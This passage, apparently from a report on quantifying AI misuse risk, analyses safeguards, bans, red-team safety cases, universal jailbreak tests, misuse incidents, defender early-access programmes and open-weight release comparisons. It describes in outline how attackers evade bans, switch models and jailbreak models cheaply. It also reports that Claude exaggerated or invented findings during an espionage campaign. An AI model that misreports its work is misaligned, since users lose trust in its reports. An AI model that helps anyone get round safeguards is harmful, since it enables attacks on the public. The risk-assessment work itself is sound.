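The denominator is the chance that a try either succeeds or gets the attacker banned. If neither happens, the attacker tries again. Without bans, any attacker who kept trying would eventually get through, even though the safeguards stop 95% of tries.

### Skill, new accounts and other models

The 21% figure is right only if all attackers are equally good at evasion. If a tenth of them have a 50% chance of evading the safeguards on each try and the rest have none, the average chance per try is still 5%. But 83% of the skilled tenth eventually get through, which is only about 8% of all attackers.

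Attackers who get past the safeguards may also be the more dangerous ones. Suppose the most able fifth of attackers succeed 35% of the time with AI and 4% without it, while the others succeed 5% and 0.25% of the time. The averages are still 11% and 1%. But if the able fifth are the ones who obtain assistance, average success is 7.2% instead of 3%. If the same number of less able attackers obtain it, average success is about 2%. Which estimate is closer depends on whether people who are good at evading safeguards are also good at the attack itself, and someone skilled with AI models may not be skilled in a laboratory.

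The sum also holds only if a banned attacker cannot come back. If the outcome on each account is independent, the chance of getting through rises from 21% with one account to 50% with three and 90% with ten. If bans only cause delay, every attacker who keeps trying eventually gets through. An attacker with a 5% chance per try fails 19 times on average before succeeding and receives about 3.8 bans. If returning takes five days after each ban, bans delay the attacker by about 19 days on average.

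Attackers can also switch models. If a second model with weak safeguards would raise their success probability to 6%, the 80% who fail with the first model would use the second, and average success would be 7% instead of 3%. However, the first model's marginal risk would fall from two percentage points to one, because without it everyone would use the second model and succeed 6% of the time.

### A template for a safety case

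A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose model could help attackers if it had no safeguards. The developer argues that the safeguards keep the expected harm added by the model within a set limit. The paper is a template and doesn't report tests of any real safeguards.

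The argument covers only novices with less than $30,000 who follow one route to large-scale harm. The developer must therefore also show that the model could not push risk above the threshold in any other way, for instance by helping experts. Clymer and colleagues leave that to expert judgement based on capability evaluations. In Righetti's model, people with doctorates account for 18% of the risk even with AI, so a substantial part of the risk is left to judgement.

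To measure the safeguards, the developer hires a *red team* to try to get past them. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. Each red-teamer tries to get useful answers, and graders score every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). This produces a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they had gotten the model to fulfill after a given number of hours.

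Bans would interrupt the red-teamers' work, so the developer measures the delay from bans separately. The red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when an account would have been banned and adds time to their score. A second team measures how much time to add by trying to regain access after a ban, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use.

The method overstates risk only if red-teamers are at least as capable and motivated as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying contractors a bonus for success, excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer, and running a public competition alongside. They also let red-teamers choose the easiest requests first, which a real attacker often cannot do.

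### From hours to deaths

The uplift model turns these hours into expected harm. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the damage per success (D) and how long attackers are willing to work, as a probability distribution f(t). They also estimate the chance of success after t months of work, without AI and with an unrestricted model. The harm that the safeguarded model adds is

added harm = a × D × ∫ [p_safeguarded(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

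The paper's formula for the case without AI uses the curve for the unrestricted model, apparently by mistake, since it should use p_none under the paper's definitions.

The red-team result enters through a second equation:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the attacker has made, Q is the number made per month with an unrestricted model, and E(r) is the extra time spent on evasion. Attackers take longer to reach the same chance of success as before, and some give up in the meantime.

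Righetti's perseverance curve can serve as f(t). In this invented example, there are two attempts a year, each success kills 100,000 people, and attackers have a 10% chance of success once they have done the necessary work.

| | Months of work needed | Attackers who last that long | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12 | 8% | 1,667 |
| AI without safeguards | 3 | 33% | 6,667 |
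| AI with safeguards that cost three months | 6 | 17% | 3,333 |

Safeguards reduce the added deaths from 5,000 to 1,667 a year, entirely by deterring attackers who would have lasted three months but not six. Across Righetti's range for perseverance, between 26% and 41% of the uplift remains, or about 860 to 2,400 deaths a year.

The second equation can give absurd results for very strong safeguards. If evasion took a year, the work would take 15 months and expected deaths would fall to 1,333, fewer than without AI. This happens because attackers in the model keep using the AI even when it slows them down. Most real attackers would presumably stop, so an analyst should not let the success probability fall below its value without AI.

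Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions, "some of which are false", but think cautious estimates can compensate for all of them. Most of the assumptions could lead an analyst to underestimate the risk.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| An attack takes at least two weeks of work | A better model might make it quicker |
| The number of attempts is fixed | Better odds might attract more attackers; Righetti doubles the rate for this reason |
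| Attempts are independent | Attackers may learn from one another |
| AI matters only because it saves time | It might make attacks possible that no amount of time would, or make them deadlier |
| Attackers make the same requests as they would without safeguards | They may skip the best-guarded ones and find those answers elsewhere |
| Extra requests per day do not help | An attacker who gets through may want many answers before the developer reacts |

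### A month to react

The safeguards may fail after release, when many more people are looking for weaknesses. The imaginary developer therefore keeps testing, pays outsiders to report flaws and promises to fix any dangerous weakness, or restrict access, within a month.

Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which someone finds a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets a model to answer almost any prohibited request. Risk takes time to rise because attackers still have months of work to do. With the example settings, risk crosses the threshold after three months, so a response from the developer within a month is soon enough.

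The same delay would be far too long for many cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a software company's data in bulk within hours of first entering its systems. Clymer and colleagues leave attacks this fast as an open problem. They also call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that combining many cautious assumptions could burden companies with false alarms.

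### Confidence in the argument

A safety case can reach a reassuring figure through faulty reasoning. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how likely this is. Their figures do not apply directly to safeguards, because they examined a case arguing that a model is too weak to help with cyberattacks. They compare the problem to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun all day and such forecasts are wrong one time in twenty, listeners should have 95% confidence in the prediction.

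Barrett and colleagues worked on a fragment of the case with seven components, all of which had to hold. They combined the confidence in each component in two ways:

product: p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

sum of doubts: 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

Multiplying the confidence in each component assumes that the doubts are independent. Adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 100% gives a minimum confidence that holds however the doubts are related. By either method, 95% confidence in the whole fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in every component. They doubt that anyone could be so sure of claims about future events.

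Clymer and colleagues' outline has eleven claims at its lowest level, such as that the red team is more capable than real novices. If a developer were 95% sure of each claim, its confidence that all eleven are true would be 57% if the claims were independent, and could be as low as 45% if they were not. To be 95% sure of all eleven, the developer would need about 99.5% confidence in each. This is a harsh test, because risk could stay below the threshold even if one claim were false. For example, if the red team were slightly weaker than real attackers, an overestimate of the number of attempts might make up for it.

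An estimate of expected harm should also include the chance that the safety case is wrong. Suppose a model would add 100 deaths a year if the safety case is sound and 5,000 if it isn't. If the developer is 95% confident that it is sound, expected added harm is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 5,000 = 345 deaths a year. The 5% chance that it is wrong contributes 250 of those deaths, so a developer who reports only the 100 leaves out most of the expected harm.

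Barrett and colleagues had AI models play a panel of experts to estimate the probability of each doubt. This makes the procedure easy to repeat but doesn't ensure that its answers are right. The researchers conclude that quantifying confidence is very difficult, though trying to do so exposes weak points in the argument. They recommend that people outside the company look for flaws.

### Current measurements

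Published tests of real safeguards mostly measure how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of such testing. The time its testers needed rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). Every system they tested still had some weakness.

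Newer models have the same problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in spring 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. In July, Forkast reported that the institute had also found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in GPT-5.6 Sol.

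Six hours of expert work would hardly change the example above. Even a novice who took fifty times as long would need 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks, less than the three months assumed there. With a universal jailbreak, effort also no longer grows with the number of requests, because an attacker only has to find the jailbreak once. If someone else finds and shares it, the attacker may need almost no effort.

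*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with the institute's, since a jailbreak may exist and still cost more than $14,000 to find. But the richest novices that Clymer and colleagues consider could afford $14,000, and attackers have no reason to spend that much if either of the cheaper models is good enough for their purpose.

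The effort a jailbreak takes doesn't show how much harm it enables. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a scale that covers both. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the scale gives 0 to 3 points each for the ability gained, the range of attacks it covers, and how easy the jailbreak is to find and to use. The ability gained matters most. It scores zero if attackers could do as much with tools they already have, so the same jailbreak's rating can fall as other models improve.

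Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, which matters most for open-weight models. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", meaning further training by whoever downloads the model.

### Attackers whom developers catch

Developers' misuse reports are the most direct evidence about real attackers, but they cover only the attackers developers notice. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group, labelled GTG-1002, that used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

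Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to six, the success rate was 10–20% per target. We can't estimate uplift from this rate, because nobody knows how many of the same targets the group would have broken into without AI. Anthropic notes that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the group had to check its results. The damage is also unknown, because Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, and the group seems to have given other teams its access to the breached systems.

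In this case, detection came too late to prevent the first intrusions. Sustained activity eventually exposed the group, so a group that attacked three organisations instead of 30 might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic then spent ten days investigating and banned accounts as it found them. A factor chain that divides attackers into those who obtain assistance and those who don't fails to account for a group that loses access partway through an attack. An analyst could add a factor for the share of an attack completed before the ban.

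In Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed a larger group of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. It could explain all of it if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching the riskier accounts relative to the others.

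The 832 accounts are not a count of attackers or attempts, because one person may hold several accounts and Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. The total number of malicious accounts would be about 1,700 if they included half of them, and about 17,000 if they included 5%. Their risk rating adds up scores for the attacker, the model's contribution and the impact, because multiplying the scores would give zero to someone who had built working malware but not yet used it. The rating suits an investigator deciding which account to examine first, but it isn't a probability of success, and the scores can't go into a factor chain.

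Anthropic's 2026 report is more useful on bans and switching. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported regions access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and the platform used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. Another researcher, who was planning experiments on bird flu, worked with Claude for weeks, but the safeguards confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic estimates gave mostly clerical help. Here the safeguards reduced the quality of the assistance without cutting it off, so an estimate based only on the 11% and 1% success rates would miss this effect.

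These researchers are poor evidence of how many attackers there are, because Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Anthropic also warns that its published cases "aren't typical misuse". It found almost no misuse of its strongest models, but this could be due to good safeguards, restricted access or attackers who escaped notice.

Comparing two independent lists of known attacks could give a rough idea of how many attackers go undetected. If a developer knew of 40 AI-assisted attacks, police knew of 30, and six were on both lists, the estimated total would be 40 × 30 / 6 = 200. The true total would probably be higher, because conspicuous attacks are more likely to appear on both lists.

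### Stopping attacks outside the model

Safeguards only limit misuse of one developer's model, while interdiction can stop any attacker, whether or not they use AI. In the opening example, if safeguards halved the share of attackers who get help, from 20% to 10%, the average success rate would fall from 3% to 2%. If police or suppliers instead stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, it would fall to 1.5%. Both measures halve the uplift, but interdiction also halves the baseline.

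Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens. No model so far includes a measurement of how often this works, and Active Site's trial did not test it. Test orders would measure how often suppliers notice a suspicious request, though the results would still need adjusting for attackers who choose their supplier.

The evidence on policing comes from past plots, many of which ended in arrest. These records overstate police success if they omit plots that nobody discovered. Police work can also depend on safeguards. Clymer and colleagues include reports to the authorities among the imaginary developer's safeguards, and Anthropic notified the authorities about GTG-1002. An arrest stops an attacker who could otherwise switch to another model after losing an account.

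Network defence has the most data, since companies face attacks every day. SaferAI's estimates imply that about 89% of ransomware attempts against small firms fail for technical reasons even without AI. That figure already includes the effect of existing defences, so an analyst who multiplied it by a separate factor for interdiction would count those defences twice. The failure rate may also change as attackers adopt AI. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents reworked its malware whenever security products detected it, which could make each detection less useful to defenders.

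## Giving defenders early access: offensive and defensive effects together

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers. A *gross* estimate of uplift includes only what attackers gain, while a *net* estimate subtracts the harm that defenders prevent with AI. The two estimates differ most when a developer lets defenders use a powerful model first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 and OpenAI did with the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra.

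### Who received access

Anthropic announced its programme on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use Mythos Preview to search their own and open-source software for flaws and to test their systems with simulated attacks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

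On 2 June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. GovAI puts the initial group at roughly 150, but Anthropic's figure is about 50.

The terms of access then changed several times. In June, US export controls made the next version, Mythos 5, unavailable until the government approved access for a set of American organisations. In August, business customers could start running security scans with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't give the model other instructions, which makes misuse harder. Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered vetted security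 professionals three levels of access. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has a Blue level for most defenders and a Red level for specialists who need to develop and test exploits (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Members accept identity checks, monitoring and limits on use. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it planned to give the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first and to Daybreak Blue members later. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers include the US government, but OpenAI declined to name the companies among them. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), ordinary customers were to get Astra within days of its launch, without its most powerful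 cyber functions.

### What defenders have found and fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software by late May. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed in total.

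More detailed figures exist for open-source software, whose code anybody can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 such projects itself. Reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious; 91% were real, and 62% were both real and serious. Anthropic then reported flaws to the maintainers so that they could write *patches*, updates that fix the flaws. The next table compares the totals on Anthropic's website in May, as copied in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), with those that Anthropic (2026) published in November.

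| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were early in the 90 days they normally have before a flaw becomes public, some of them fix flaws without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90 days have now passed for flaws reported by May, so the first reason no longer explains their delay. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, 61% of the flaws would have no known patch more than five months later.

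Many more flaws may be waiting. The security company VulnCheck calculated that Anthropic had reported less than 10% of its findings to maintainers.

OpenAI has published less about results. Its researchers used an earlier model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to find a serious flaw in the Chrome browser, which Google fixed. They also found over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, which OpenAI was still disclosing in August. In its September announcement, OpenAI said it was disclosing two previously unknown flaws that Astra had found during a test, but it did not say how many flaws outside defenders had fixed with the model.

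### From fixed flaws to harm prevented

In a factor chain, fixing flaws lowers the success probability. Faster detection also lowers it if defenders stop the intruder in time, and otherwise reduces the consequence. Better backups and quicker recovery also reduce the consequence. At one of Anthropic's partner banks, for example, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email account.

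A count of fixed flaws can't serve directly as a factor in the chain, because an attacker may need only one of the flaws that remain. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one, and so will almost certainly find at least one. If defenders fix 80 flaws at random, the attacker still has a 64% chance of finding at least one of the other 20. But if defenders fix the 80 that are easiest to find, and the attacker has only a 1% chance of finding each of the rest, that chance falls to 18%.

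The benefit therefore depends on whether attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws. GovAI thinks automation might increase the overlap, although using different models and instructions might reduce it. VulnCheck found 18 flaws on Anthropic's list that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is some evidence of overlap. But an analyst should not credit those fixes to Mythos, since they happened without Anthropic's report.

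Patches also don't stop attackers who get in without exploiting software flaws. In its model of ransomware attacks on small firms, SaferAI assumes that only 29% of the relevant gangs get in through such flaws.

### Combining the effects

In this invented example, AI lets attackers make 50% more attempts and raises their success probability by half. Defenders who use AI cut the success probability by 40% and the damage per success by 20%.

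| | No AI | Attackers only | Defenders only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Success probability | 2% | 3% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Successful attacks | 20 | 45 | 12 | 27 |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $5 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $225 million | $48 million | $108 million |

The gross uplift is $125 million a year, but the net uplift is only $8 million. There are still 35% more successful attacks than without AI, so the number of victims can increase greatly even when the net change in dollars is small.

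An analyst has to put both effects into the chain before multiplying the factors, because how much defenders' use of AI saves depends on whether attackers have it too. It saves $52 million when attackers don't have AI and $117 million when they do, since there are then more attacks to stop and each is more likely to succeed. Estimating the effects separately would mean subtracting $52 million from $125 million, and the resulting net uplift of $73 million would be too high.

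A restricted release is meant to produce the outcome in the "defenders only" column. It would more than halve expected harm as long as attackers didn't get the model.

### When defenders benefit

The *offence-defence balance* compares the cost of attack with the cost of defence. GovAI measures it as the defender's spending divided by the least an attacker must spend to reach a given chance of success. A technology favours offence if it raises this ratio. The ratio depends on who the attacker and defender are, so AI could favour ransomware gangs over hospitals without favouring foreign spies over a well-defended government network.

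A change in favour of offence does not necessarily increase expected harm. GovAI gives the example of states that can already build a damaging worm but hardly ever want to release one. AI might help these states more than it helps defenders, but the risk of a worm could fall because defenders would fix more flaws and the states would still have no reason to attack.

For worms, GovAI expects the advantage to change over time.

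| Activity | Who gains from AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Unclear | Both sides can search |
| Writing exploits | Attackers | They can use a flaw sooner |
| Writing patches | Defenders | They can fix a flaw sooner |
| Installing patches | Attackers, for up to about three months | AI does less to speed up installation |
| Checking software before release | Defenders, after about 6–12 months | Safer versions gradually replace old ones |
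| Responding to major attacks | Defenders, in the longer term | Attacks lead companies to improve security |

GovAI judges that more capable models would increase the risk from worms for between two weeks and three months, unless governments or companies got patches installed faster. The longer-term effect is unclear. In data from 2008 to 2014, half of users had installed a patch after about 100 days. Users seem to be quicker now, and GovAI thinks 90% plausibly install patches for widely used software within two weeks to three months. That may still be too slow, because a new patch can show attackers where the flaw was. In one test GovAI cites, Mythos wrote working demonstrations of attacks for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

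A joint report by three security organisations, quoted in CyberScoop, concluded that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers can exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

The delay can cancel much of the defensive gain. If attackers in the example get AI at the start of a year and better defences take effect six months later, expected harm for the year is half of $225 million plus half of $108 million, or $166.5 million. If defenders have a four-month head start, attackers face the old defences for only two months, and the total falls by $39 million to $127.5 million. The head start saves the same amount if defences take a full year to improve, but the total with the head start is then $186 million, much closer to the gross figure.

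The choice of period can also determine whether the estimate shows a net harm or a net benefit. GovAI suggests that developers who set capability thresholds consider only the first 6–12 months after release, partly because open-weight models without safeguards would probably have caught up by then. But safer new software would only begin to help around then, so an estimate for this period would include most of the temporary increase in risk and little of the lasting benefit.

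### The survey on release policies

In the first wave of its worm survey, GovAI asked the 21 respondents to compare three ways of releasing a model that lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop elite exploits. The first was an open-weight release without safeguards. The second was a closed release in which the model refuses harmful requests. Five testers could not fully jailbreak it in a week, but ten could in two months. The third was an open-weight release without safeguards after a four-month head start for defenders. During those four months, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of security testers would have the unrestricted model, while everyone else would use the closed version.

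The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage would be less likely with either the closed model or the head start than with immediate open release. Respondents disagreed strongly about how much less likely, and some expected only a small effect.

Respondents thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers. Many worried that sophisticated groups would steal the model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits to others. Respondents often said that a four-month head start might be too short, because defenders have so much software to protect and would struggle to decide which flaws to fix first. Some argued that publishing the weights afterwards would cancel the benefit.

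Theft of the model does less harm if defenders have already improved their software. In the worked example, expected harm under restricted access is $48 million a year if attackers never get the model and $108 million if they get it after defences have improved. If theft could happen only after that improvement, the programme would reduce expected harm below the original $100 million unless the chance of theft was above 87%. If the theft came before defences had improved, expected harm would be $225 million, and a 30% chance of theft would be enough for the programme to increase expected harm.

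The survey does not directly estimate the effect of Project Glasswing, which includes about 200 organisations instead of seven and has no planned open-weight release. Respondents who considered the closed model also had to assume that open-weight models had not improved since August 2024, which is no longer realistic. But the dashboard supports the worry about time, because almost seven months after the programme began, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

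The head start over other developers may also be short. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In May, Mythos Preview was the strongest model on the ExploitBench benchmark. By 1 September, OpenAI's Astra had a perfect score on it, though OpenAI warned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI also restricted access to Astra, but a later developer might not restrict its own model.

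### Whether to report a net figure

A gross estimate overstates the harm whenever defenders benefit, and it can lead to the wrong choice of policy. Withholding a model from everyone and giving it only to defenders both produce a gross uplift of zero, but in the example expected harm is $100 million under the first policy and $48 million under the second. A gross estimate also omits the defensive benefit lost when safeguards block defenders as well as attackers. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to hinder legitimate users more at launch than it ultimately intends.

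One objection to netting is that the people who gain may not be the people at risk. Large software companies got Mythos first, while a small firm benefits only once it installs their patches. If half of the attempts in the example hit firms without better defences, the total rises from $108 million to $166.5 million. If attackers can recognise those firms and attack only them, the total returns to $225 million.

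Another objection is that defenders may not need the model under assessment. Anthropic reports that its customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, far more than the 97 open-source flaws patched by then under the Mythos programme. The comparison is not quite fair, because those customers were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. But the result shows that weaker models can provide part of the defensive benefit.

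The same example gives very different results for a new model's marginal risk, depending on what each side already has:

| Before the new model | Expected harm before | Expected harm after | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has comparable AI | $100 million | $108 million | +$8 million |
| Only defenders have it | $48 million | $108 million | +$60 million |
| Only attackers have it | $225 million | $108 million | −$117 million |

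Developers also have an interest in emphasising defensive gains, and they publish most of the evidence for them. Outsiders can check whether a flaw has a patch, but nobody can observe the attacks it prevented. An analyst should therefore give the gross and net figures side by side, and state when the defensive gains are expected and who will receive them. Because finding flaws alone does not protect anyone, a developer that relies on the net figure should be able to show that defenders have installed the patches.

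### Biology

Subtracting defensive benefits from offensive harm is harder to justify for biological attacks. *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes biological risks as self-replicating and inherently easier to cause than to defend against. It also argues that dangerous ability in biology will probably emerge gradually instead of crossing one clear line, so a developer may not know when to give defenders early access.

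In Righetti's model, AI could help defenders by improving disease surveillance, which might lower the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, or by speeding up vaccines and treatments, which would lower the death toll. His central values give about 4,300 expected deaths a year without AI and 34,000 with it. If defenders halved both the chance that a release becomes an epidemic and the death toll, about 8,600 expected deaths a year would remain, twice the number without AI. Defenders would need to prevent 87% of the deaths to cancel out AI's help to attackers, compared with 56% of the damage in the cyber example.

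Those gains would also take longer to arrive. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, while a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Development of the first COVID-19 vaccines was exceptionally fast, but regulators still authorised them almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. A four-month head start could help researchers design a vaccine, but they would often not know which virus to prepare for.

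Biological attacks are also slower, which gives defenders some time to improve measures that don't depend on the particular virus, such as surveillance and DNA order screening. An analyst could include these measures once they are in use and tested, but should not lower the estimate of the coming year's risk to account for lives that a future vaccine might save.

Faster vaccine development would also save people from natural epidemics, perhaps many more than AI-assisted attackers would kill. That could be a good reason to release a model, but it belongs in a comparison of the model's overall harms and benefits. Subtracting those lives from the misuse estimate would make an attack look less likely or less deadly than it is.

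## Sharing out the risk among models and developers: the Beam release

When several models could help the same attacker, an analyst has to decide how much of the harm to attribute to each. Developers of open-weight models usually do this by estimating a release's marginal risk relative to existing open models. Reflection took this approach in 2026 for Beam, its first open-weight model, and rated the added risk from biological weapons as "Limited".

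Two former DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection in 2024, and Nvidia is one of its backers. According to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*, the company presented Beam on 5 October as a rival to Chinese open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* that the company published the weights on 16 October. Beam's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and modify the model.

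Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reported that Reflection planned to publish its safety results alongside the weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which contains those results, is dated November. If no earlier version came out with the weights, outsiders could check the safety argument only after the release was irreversible.

### Beam against twelve other models

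Under Reflection's Open Safety Framework, a Limited rating means that a model neither materially shifts the balance between offence and defence nor materially expands the threats, compared with similar open-weight models. Reflection tested Beam and twelve other open models on several biology benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Beam | Best score | Expert reference score | Beam's rank among 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
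| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61% | 61% | 31% | 1 |
| Practical virology | 52% | 56.4% | 21.1% | 3 (tied) |
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 59.3% | 33% | 8 |
| Advanced biology problems | 37.9% | 47.9% | 14% | 8 |

Beam's first place on the pathogen benchmark means little, because the top five models scored within one percentage point of each other. All 13 models beat the expert reference score. If any one of the top five were unavailable, an attacker could probably get similar help from the other four, so comparing each model with the rest would show almost no added risk from any of them.

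Reflection also ran a planning trial with 20 people from non-STEM backgrounds who had at most an undergraduate education. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Each participant had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus in a laboratory, with help only from their assigned model. An expert marked the plans on 14 weighted indicators, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far through the sequence of stages a plan succeeded.

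| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Highest score | about 4 | 56 |

The person who scored 56 earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. Without that person, the group's mean would be about 1.1. Only three of the 20 participants scored above zero, so one group would have had at least two of them even if the models helped equally. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about which model helps more. Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant, and that the trial covered a single virus and left out laboratory skill, troubleshooting and access to materials.

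Reflection nonetheless concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial had no group without AI, but such a group could hardly have scored much below Beam's 0.4. The small sample is a bigger problem. With one nonzero score in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the share of novices who would score above zero with Beam runs from under 1% to about 45%. Five hours may also have been too short for either model's help to show up in the scores.

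Beam's refusals might also have lowered its score. In Reflection's tests, Beam refused or redirected 83% of harmful requests about biological weapons, compared with 63% for Kimi K3. But people who download Beam can train it to stop refusing. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned versions of its Inkling models to assess this risk, but the biological tests that Reflection describes include no such fine-tuning.

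### Code World Model and the moving baseline

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) makes a similar argument for a weaker model specialised in programming. Meta compared it with three open models: Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Code World Model solved 10 of the 40 Cybench exercises, while the others solved between 7 and 11. On the pathogen benchmark it scored 31%, compared with 48% for gpt-oss-120b. Meta concluded that an open release was unlikely to meaningfully increase cyber, chemical or biological risk beyond what existing models posed.

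Meta's case is easier to make than Reflection's, because Code World Model was clearly behind the best comparison model on the main biology tests. However, Meta also left out malicious fine-tuning, assuming that the attacker would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption fails if one expert retrains the model and shares the result with novices. Meta says it intends to explore such fine-tuning in future evaluations.

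The baseline had risen considerably by the time Reflection made its comparison. On the pathogen benchmark, gpt-oss-120b scored 48%, the highest of the four models Meta compared. The lowest score among the 13 models Reflection compared was also about 48%. The two companies may not have used identical questions, but a model could apparently score 12 points higher than every model in Meta's comparison and add nothing in Reflection's.

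In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded in its own assessment that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities. After OpenAI released the model, Meta and Reflection both included it in their baselines.

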